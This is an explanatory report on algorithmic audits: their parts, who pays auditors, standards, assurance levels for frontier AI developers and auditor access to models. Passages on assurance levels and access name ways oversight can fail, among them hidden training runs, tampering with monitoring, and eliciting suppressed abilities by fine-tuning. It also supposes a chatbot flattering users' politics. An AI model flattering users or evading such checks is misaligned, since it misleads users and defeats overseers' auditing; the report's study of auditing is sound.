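# Algorithmic audits: what auditors need to see, and whether the system tested is the system in use

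## What an algorithmic audit is and how it is meant to create accountability

An algorithmic audit examines an automated system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reports a finding. These systems include those that sort job applicants, set welfare payments, rank social media posts or analyse faces, as well as general-purpose AI models, which answer almost any request. The practice draws on both accounting and social science. Accountants have long checked company books on behalf of people outside the company, and algorithmic auditors likewise report to someone who relies on their word. Social scientists have sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, to see whether the replies differ. Algorithmic auditors can often test for discrimination in a similar way, without seeing how the system reached its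 decision.

### The parts of an audit

If a company uses software to choose which applicants get an interview, the subject of the audit is that software as the company has set it up. The audit criteria might be a limit on how far acceptance rates may differ between men and women. The evidence is a record of what the software did with a set of applications, the finding is whether it kept within the limit, and the recipient is whoever can act on that finding. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists the possible recipients as the audited company, the public, a regulator or a court. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the auditor must work separately from the engineers who built the system, even if the same firm employs both, and that the examination must aim to hold someone to account.

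A benchmark test lacks several of these parts. It is a fixed set of questions or images with known answers, and it yields a score. An auditor may use that score as evidence, but the score alone comes with no pass mark, and no one has to respond to it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an impact assessment as an inquiry, more open-ended than an audit, into what a system may do to people, usually carried out by the organisation that wants to use it. In practice, people often use these terms interchangeably. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, sensibly suggests looking past the label to how specific the inquiry is and how much control the developer has over it.

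Audits of decisions about people often measure the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share who receive a favourable decision. If a tool accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. This gap is evidence, but it becomes a finding only when the auditor judges it against a criterion. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, the lower rate should be at least 0.8 of the higher, and this tool falls short because 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. An auditor whose criterion allowed a gap of up to 0.20 would pass the same tool. The gap does not show why the rates differ, since the groups may have differed in relevant experience. If the 200 applicants are a sample from a much larger pool, the estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.29.

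### More than a model

A model is the trained software that turns an input into an output. People are affected by the deployed system, which is the model together with its settings, instructions, filters, thresholds and human users, as it operates on real cases. If the hiring software scores each applicant and the employer interviews everyone above 70, raising the cut-off to 80 can widen or close the parity gap without changing the model.

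The people who use a system matter as much as its software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and that estimate strongly affects the result a jury may hear. The drafters of the relevant standard wanted laboratories to test analysts and software together, but in the five audit reports the paper examined, the laboratories mostly measured the software.

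Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose further widening audits of leading AI companies to cover computing hardware and how the companies make decisions, because a model can cause harm through theft or internal use before any customer uses it.

### Who audits, who pays and who opens the door

The usual terms, first-, second- and third-party audit, are confusing because authors disagree about which one covers an audit by a hired firm. For Costanza-Chock and her co-authors, a third party has no contract with the audited company. Raji, Xu and colleagues apply the term to ostensibly independent bodies hired to do the audit, while Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal". A company's statement that it has passed a "third-party audit" therefore means little unless readers know who paid the auditor. The terms internal, contracted and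 independent outside audit are clearer.

In an internal audit, the company pays its own staff to examine the system and decides what they may see. They usually have broad access and know whom to ask for a fix. Outsiders seldom learn the results, which is partly why it made headlines in 2018 that Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal auditors also depend on the goodwill of the people they criticise. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

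A contracted auditor is an outside firm or research team. The audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor and sets the terms of access. These arrangements vary, even between two makers of hiring software, Pymetrics and HireVue. Pymetrics let academic contractors examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and the team published its methods and results. Other researchers objected in an open letter when Pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had funded and its employees had co-written. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then made readers agree to a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the contents. A government could choose and pay the auditor instead, which would remove one source of pressure on the auditor.

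Independent auditors have no contract with the company and are funded by universities, newspapers, charities and foundations. Companies usually don't give them inside access, so they work with black-box access, sending inputs and reading outputs as any customer could, or they gather public records and data that users donate. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that the score wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Independent auditors can choose what to examine and publish what they find, but their access is insecure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe their models risk losing it or facing legal threats. Regulators that can legally demand documents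 are in a stronger position.

### The chain from finding to consequence

Much of the auditing literature builds on the definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a particular body such as a parliament, a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, a lost reputation or a forced resignation. The consequences have to be possible, even if no one imposes them. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it.

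An audit supplies the information on which the forum judges, but the steps that follow can fail. If the company keeps the report confidential, the forum has no findings to question it about. If the auditor addresses the public, perhaps nobody acts on the finding. Bovens points out that many public audit offices can expose waste but must leave enforcement to parliament.

Facebook's civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020 failed at the last step, enforcement. The company commissioned the audit under pressure from Congress and campaign groups, and the auditors harshly criticized its handling of hate speech and voter suppression in an 89-page report. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change they called for, and no one had the power to make it do so.

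Accountability can also fail at the first step, when the company that must answer for a system does not control it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes this problem for firms that rent a language model from a provider. In September 2025, Facchini audited four such models for bias in investment decisions. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the channel used for the test. The fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. A fund that relied on the old result would be explaining behavior it could not see or change.

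### Gender Shades and what the companies changed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outside audit, was done without a regulator's backing. It tested three commercial services that classify a face in a photograph as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test collection and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled their own audit set, the collection of inputs on which an auditor tests a system. It held official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

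The companies received the paper in December 2017 with all company names removed, and the version that named them came out in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out. By then all three named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in a little over six months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the worst-served and best-served of four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned women and men).

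| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the follow-up does not prove the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they had improved too. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so coincidence seems unlikely.

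How much the products improved depends partly on how confident the software must be for an answer to count. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers in which the software was more than 99% confident, but the auditors counted every answer. A customer who accepts every answer gets an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

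The repair was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, and suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders examine. The companies went further in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market and Microsoft and Amazon temporarily stopped selling the technology to US police. They did so after nationwide protests over racial justice, and the audit was one of several sources of pressure on them.

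### How often audits lead to consequences

*Gender Shades* is not typical. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They judged concrete effects, such as a recall, a redesign or a ban, to be fairly uncommon. Among academic audits of products and models, some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of abstracts and "accountability" in only 14%. Word counts are a crude measure of purpose, but these fit the survey's broader observation that academics tend to stop once they have published and seldom make demands.

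Journalists' audits had the most demonstrable effects. They helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and contributed to a US Justice Department settlement over Facebook's tools for targeting housing advertisements. The British legal group Foxglove helped reverse the algorithmic grading of school-leaving exams, and the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million over children's data. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear or unstated. Birhane and colleagues conclude that auditors achieve more when they name a specific system and remedy.

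The comparison somewhat favors the journalists because the survey compares a wide range of academic papers with two of the most prominent news outlets in the field, and a paper's effects may take years to appear. The survey cannot give a success rate for either group. It does show that a competent measurement often has no effect, and that what happens around the measurement matters at least as much as the measurement itself.

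### Audits as cover

An audit that changes nothing may do harm as well as waste money, because a company can take credit for it while a harmful practice continues. Goodman and Tréhu call this "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They cite a privacy assessment of Google, required under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, that suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts were ruling against the company.

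The DNA audits provide newer evidence. Jin and colleagues found that all five reports could count as compliant with the standard. Its drafters had wanted laboratories to use observed failures to set limits on the software's use, but none of the reports did so. In one criminal case, a federal court treated compliance with such standards as a point in favour of admitting the software's output. The study covers only five reports and does not show that the software was wrong in that case or any other, but it documents how an audit can satisfy a vague standard and then reassure a judge.

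In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objected to audits on more political grounds. It argued that large companies build and license the auditing tools themselves, and can absorb audits as a cost of doing business. It also argued that audits draw effort away from outright bans and do not address whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

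Raji and colleagues, who defend audits, agree that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability. Drawing on older fields such as finance, food labelling and nursing-home inspection, they argue that results depend on who picks the target, who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who must act on the report. The DNA cases also lend them some support, because judges could enforce a limit that an audit had stated. In two other prosecutions, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own audit had covered.

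The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. The AI Now Institute credits outside audits such as *Gender Shades* with galvanising opposition to harmful systems, and prefers inspections in which a regulator checks for breach of a clear rule. It objects to policy centred on audits that companies commission and control, and the record of HireVue and Facebook supports that objection. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI companies, propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They have no settled answer on how to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they examine, and call for urgent work on alternatives.

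## Setting the claim, the criteria and the level of assurance

Suppose an employer says that the software it uses to sort job applicants is fair. An auditor cannot confirm or refute this claim, because it does not specify a version of the software, a group of applicants or a measure of fairness. The employer could answer almost any bad result by saying it meant something else. Before any testing, the auditor and the employer have to agree in writing on what the claim commits the employer to.

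### From a promise to an auditable claim

In this invented case, the employer uses version 4.2 of the tool, which scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The claim has to name both the version and the cut-off, because a change to either can change who gets an interview. It also has to state the population and period, which here are everyone who completed an application for a customer-service job between 1 January and 30 June 2026. People who started the form but didn't finish it fall outside the claim, which matters if the form drives away more women than men.

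Testing whether the tool is "fair" requires a measure and a threshold. The employer and the auditor choose the demographic parity gap, here the difference between the shares of men and women invited to interview, and set a limit of 0.05 in either direction. Because the auditor will work from a sample, the result could be wrong, so they also agree that the tool should have at most a 5% chance of passing if the true gap is above the limit.

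The employer now claims that version 4.2, with a cut-off of 70, invited men and women from this population at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. Suppose 40,000 people applied, and the auditor draws the records of 2,000 men and 2,000 women at random. The tool invited 600 of the men (0.30) and 560 of the women (0.28), a gap of 0.02. The standard error, which measures how far the gap in a sample of this size typically falls from the true gap, is √(0.30 × 0.70/2,000 + 0.28 × 0.72/2,000), or about 0.014. To limit the risk of wrongly confirming the claim to 5%, the auditor adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured gap and gets about 0.044, which is under 0.05. The same check for a gap in favour of women also passes, so the auditor can confirm the claim.

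With only 200 men and 200 women and the same two rates, the upper figure would be about 0.095. The auditor could neither confirm the claim nor show that the tool breached the limit, so the result would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the tool failed only when the data proved a gap above 0.05, this small sample would produce a pass, and an employer could improve its chances of passing by handing over fewer records.

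The choice of measure can matter more than the sample. An employer that invites 6% of men and 2% of women has a gap of 0.04 and meets the limit, although men are three times as likely to get an interview. For jobs with few places, a ratio test such as the four-fifths rule shows the disparity more clearly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can pick a measure because it makes the tool look good.

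### Who writes the criteria

Lawmakers can set the criteria for everyone. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, prescribes the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A fixed measure makes audits comparable and leaves the company little to negotiate, but it also writes the measure's omissions into law. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit AI systems, test them, write standards or train auditors. One pointed out that the ratio takes no account of accuracy; an employer that chose applicants to interview at random would score very well.

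Standards bodies can go into more technical detail than a statute. The interviewees broadly wanted shared standards but disagreed on who should write them, and people from several organisations proposed their own.

Auditors can also write the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own measures and pass marks where necessary, because an auditor who is close to a system may notice a risk that lawmakers did not foresee. But a company can then choose the auditor with the easiest test, and readers cannot easily compare reports based on different tests.

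The worst results come when the audited company supplies the definitions, as IBM did when it counted only its face software's most confident answers. Brundage and colleagues find that the safety policies of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely. Existing laws mostly require these companies to have a policy but set few requirements for its contents. An audit against a company's own policy can establish whether the company followed it, which customers and regulators have good reason to want to know. But a company that promises little will pass easily. Auditors of large online platforms in the EU have also had to deal with definitions supplied by the companies.

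### What the main standards require

Accountants have a general standard for this kind of work, ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues for engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. It requires the auditor to judge whether the criteria are suitable, whoever wrote them. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the people who will rely on the report. A criterion that counted only the tool's most confident decisions would probably be neither complete nor neutral. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence on an important point, the options include a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor reaches no conclusion.

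ISAE 3000 contains nothing specific to algorithms. It sets no measure of discrimination and no limit on error rates, so an auditor could comply with it and still rely on a weak test of fairness.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs its use of AI. The standard requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. A certificate covers that management system. It does not certify that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, because the standard sets no limit on how much their results may differ.

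It may not establish much about the quality of the management either. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that such standards check whether a procedure exists but not how well the organisation carries it out. One auditor said an organisation could meet certain criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount, adding, "I could build a Walmart between the two". Others found the standard too vague for two auditors to apply it the same way, even within one industry.

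ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the firms that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. These requirements guard against certifiers who do not understand AI or who rush audits, but they cannot make up for what ISO/IEC 42001 omits, because even an excellent certifier is still checking a management system.

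### Checking the process and checking the behaviour

An employer could document every bias review and still run a tool with a parity gap of 0.20, or run a tool that passes today but have no routine for testing the next update. Testing the tool's behaviour gives evidence about the version tested, while checking the process gives some reason to expect that the employer will notice when a later version goes wrong.

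Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine the two. Their method includes interviews with the people responsible at each stage of a system's life, a rubric for rating both the work and its results, and a template for the report. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The trials give early evidence that the method is usable and can find problems specific to a system. They do not show that better management leads to better behaviour, which a buyer who relies on a management certificate alone is assuming. Kim and colleagues say that establishing this link would take long studies across several fields.

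### The unfinished European standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, including many hiring tools, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in reply to a complaint. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, which write it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity".

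EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete this procedure. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, covering governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is mainly about process. The Commission's request also covers the Act's articles on data, accuracy and robustness, where standards could include more testing of how systems behave.

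Much of the rest is unfinished. In May 2026 CEN and CENELEC released for comment *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging, which they expected to publish in January and May 2027. The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties that the standards are meant to support, and its amending regulation cites the late standards as one reason (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a new date of 2 December 2027 for the category that includes hiring tools.

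CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an attempt to catch up by letting drafts approved at the comment stage skip the formal vote, with any comments left for the next version. A company could therefore gain the legal presumption by following a text with a defect that somebody had already pointed out, unless the Commission caught the problem in its review.

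There is also a dispute over who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. In August 2025, after the complaint, the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing them. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not vote or draft, and the Commission may not rewrite the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed the need for transparency. The complaint does not prove that companies weakened any particular standard, but outsiders have little means of finding out without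 the experts' affiliations.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Once the criteria are fixed, the auditor and client must decide how much confidence the opinion should give. ISAE 3000 offers two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the gap was no more than 0.05". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that it found nothing to suggest that the claim was materially wrong.

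For the hiring tool, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might trace sampled decisions back to the original logs, confirm which version was running and check the recorded sex of applicants against their forms. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview staff and look for oddities in the company's monthly totals. Readers easily miss the difference, because "we found no problem" sounds like "there is no problem" even when the auditor did little checking.

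Neither level is the same as the 5% error in the worked example, which accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the employer deleted embarrassing records before the auditor arrived, the calculation would look just as sound, but the conclusion could be wrong.

### Four levels for frontier AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI developers, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company. They stress that their cost estimates are rough. In the table, a training run is the process of creating or improving a model on a large amount of computing hardware.

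| Level | Duration and rough cost | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testing reveals; practice that departs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
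| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

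At AAL-1, auditors examine one system and largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. Some recent assessments have reached this level, although Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that other fields might not call such work an audit. An accountant might also object to the label "limited assurance", because under ISAE 3000 an auditor cannot substitute the company's statements for other evidence that should be available.

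At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its decisions with its written rules and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They still assume that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

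AAL-3 would let auditors inspect all of a company's activities, with full access to its models and authority to follow up any concern. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty. It would involve several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections and destroying sample chips to look for tampering.

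In January 2026, when the paper appeared, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible. One obstacle is that auditors at these levels must know the company has withheld nothing important, yet someone can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a hidden model, auditors would need a reliable account of how the company had used its computing hardware, but the techniques for producing one are immature.

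Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the information that would reassure an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect from theft. In principle, cryptography could let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but the methods are still too slow to use at this scale. Researchers have run mutually confidential tests inside secure hardware, though only on small models outside commercial use. These levels also call for continuous monitoring, because a finding can go out of date soon after the auditors make it. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

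The scale is preliminary, and no one has yet shown that two teams working at the same level would reach the same conclusion. Its most useful feature is that it lists what the auditor may have missed at each level. An audit report on a hiring tool, or on any other system, could include such a list.

### Independence and competence

The assurance level means little if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they examine, and would keep auditing separate from consulting. In other professions, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to independence. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor could hardly keep each client's share of its fees below that level.

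Strict rules would also shrink an already small pool of experts. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies. It suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. This is sensible, but the lead auditor could end up approving work that only the former employees understand.

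One person rarely has all the skills an audit needs. The interviewees in *Going pro?* agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but did not agree on how much of each. The technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that the methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models.

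Large accounting firms know how to run an audit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that these firms team up with AI specialists. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examine the EU and British laws on online platforms and warn that traditional auditors may reduce ambitious research methods to standard routines or lose them in layers of subcontracting. This was a forecast, made when the laws were new, but it gives anyone commissioning an audit a reason to ask who will do the technical work and whether those people can dispute the final opinion.

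### Who should pay the auditor

When the audited company pays, the business that creates the risk bears the cost, and an audit can go ahead without a new law or public fund. But the auditor wants to be hired again. Even under a rule that fees must not depend on the result, a harsh report can still lose the auditor the next contract or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a warning.

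The paper lists other possible payers, including insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a strong incentive to seek accurate answers because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is weaker for harms that no policy covers, and according to the paper, insurance is probably unsuitable for the most uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Under a levy or public fund, the client would no longer pay the auditor directly, though someone would still have to choose the auditor fairly. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. The paper doesn't recommend any particular one, but it requires that at AAL-3 the money come from someone other than the audited company.

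### Accreditation and a body to oversee auditors

Certification usually means confirming that a person, product or organisation meets a standard, and accreditation means confirming that a certifier is competent to judge. The UK's national accreditation service accredits medical laboratories, among others. Most interviewees in *Going pro?* favoured some form of both certification and accreditation, which would help clients tell skilled auditors from opportunists. Organisations such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes.

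The interviewees disagreed about who should run such schemes, and some doubted that a credential would improve audits. If the standard is weak, accreditation can give it unearned authority. The public may also assume more protection than exists. In a UK survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before going on sale.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit with government-approved standards. It could inspect audits, have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, so auditors would have more to fear than losing a client.

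Such a body would need new laws, and the companies or governments it dealt with might come to control it. Brundage and colleagues propose several sources of funding, board members from outside both industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing them. Keeping up with AI is a harder problem, because formal standards can take years to change while AI systems change in months. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the body's aims general and its testing methods flexible, although flexible methods make it easier for an auditor to be lenient. Until a body with legal powers exists, they want AI companies, insurers, investors and charities to pay for public reviews of audit quality, so some audited companies would help fund the check on their own auditors.

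## Getting access to the model, the documents and the staff

Even an independent and competent auditor can judge only what the company lets them see. An auditor who can only submit applications to a hiring tool and read the scores can compare the results for men and women, but cannot find out whether the maker's staff noticed a disparity and released the tool anyway. Researchers distinguish three main kinds of access: to a model's outputs, to its inner workings, and to related records and people.

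### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. They can send the hiring tool the same application twice with only the name changed, measure a demographic parity gap, or check whether simple requests lead a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Many outsiders can get only this kind of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives as a typical example a regulator who arrives after an incident. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that competition has made companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more attractive.

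Black-box tests show what a system does but seldom why. When a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

These tests also cannot rule out rare failures. If a fault affects 1 input in 10,000, then 1,000 randomly chosen queries will miss it about 90% of the time. The auditor would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker who looks for the fault may find it much sooner.

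A company reveals little by letting auditors query its model, but Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct it. They suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate. A cap also makes rare faults harder for auditors to find.

### White-box access

An auditor with full white-box access can also read the model's weights and activations. Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass an input through successive layers of calculation. The weights are the learned numbers used in these calculations, and the activations are the intermediate results. With the same access, the auditor can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

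*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, instead of guessing. It also describes how fine-tuning, sometimes on a small number of examples, can bring out dangerous abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

Activations can help answer questions that outputs alone can't settle. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter a user's politics. With black-box access, the only evidence they can collect against this is conversations in which the chatbot doesn't do it. With white-box access, they can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is stronger but not conclusive,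 because a better program might have succeeded.

Even with complete access to the model, auditors cannot see what its developers knew or how customers use it. The tools for interpreting activations are also imperfect, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that thorough explanations of what a network computes were hard to extend beyond simple tasks. Complete access is the riskiest kind for the company, because if the weights leak, a competitor gets the model without paying to train it and a criminal can run it without safeguards.

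"Grey-box" access falls between seeing only a model's answers and having full access to its internal workings. An example is seeing the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that these probabilities give more accurate estimates of a model's abilities than its answers alone. They can also reveal details of the model's size and design.

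Authors use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count a basic form of it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues put it outside the box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, since the label alone may mislead.

### Outside-the-box access

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a company built and deployed a system, including source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues give a longer list, which covers board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use, user complaints, signed statements by managers, and interviews with staff and directors. Their list also includes attending meetings and following a piece of work through the company from start to finish.

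This material can show whether a company followed its own release policy, which querying the model cannot show. It can also help trace a fault to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Facebook's software gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when inferring what users wanted to see, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur suggest that an audit of the training procedure might have prompted the company to justify or drop the weighting.

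Documents are a poor guide to how a system behaves, however. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues explain in *Auditing AI* that the same training data, training procedure or untrained model design can produce either a discriminatory hiring model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. When Twitter published its recommendation code, readers learned that half the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed, but they could not tell exactly how the trained system would behave.

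Cen and colleagues consider the training procedure the most likely of these materials to expose trade secrets. Details of safety filters could help an attacker get past the filters. A company can limit both risks by giving the auditor a statement in place of the evidence. For example, OpenAI once assured the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but the auditor has to take it on trust.

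The table gives the least access that can answer some common audit questions. Deeper access would often give a more reliable answer.

| Audit question | Least access needed | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model accept men and women at different rates? | Black-box | The test applicants may not resemble real ones |
| Can ordinary users get dangerous instructions from it? | Black-box, with the usual safeguards on | A more skilled tester might succeed where the auditor failed |
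| What could it do if its safeguards failed? | Black-box, on a version without them | The auditor may not draw out its full abilities |
| Has safety training merely hidden a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning | A failed attempt does not prove that the ability is absent |
| Does the model represent a user's politics internally? | Activations | The auditor's tools may miss it |
| Did the developer train it on unlawful material? | Outside-the-box: the training data | The company may hand over an incomplete dataset |
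| Did the company follow its own release policy? | Outside-the-box: decision records and interviews | Records may be missing, and staff may be reluctant to talk |

### Is black-box access enough?

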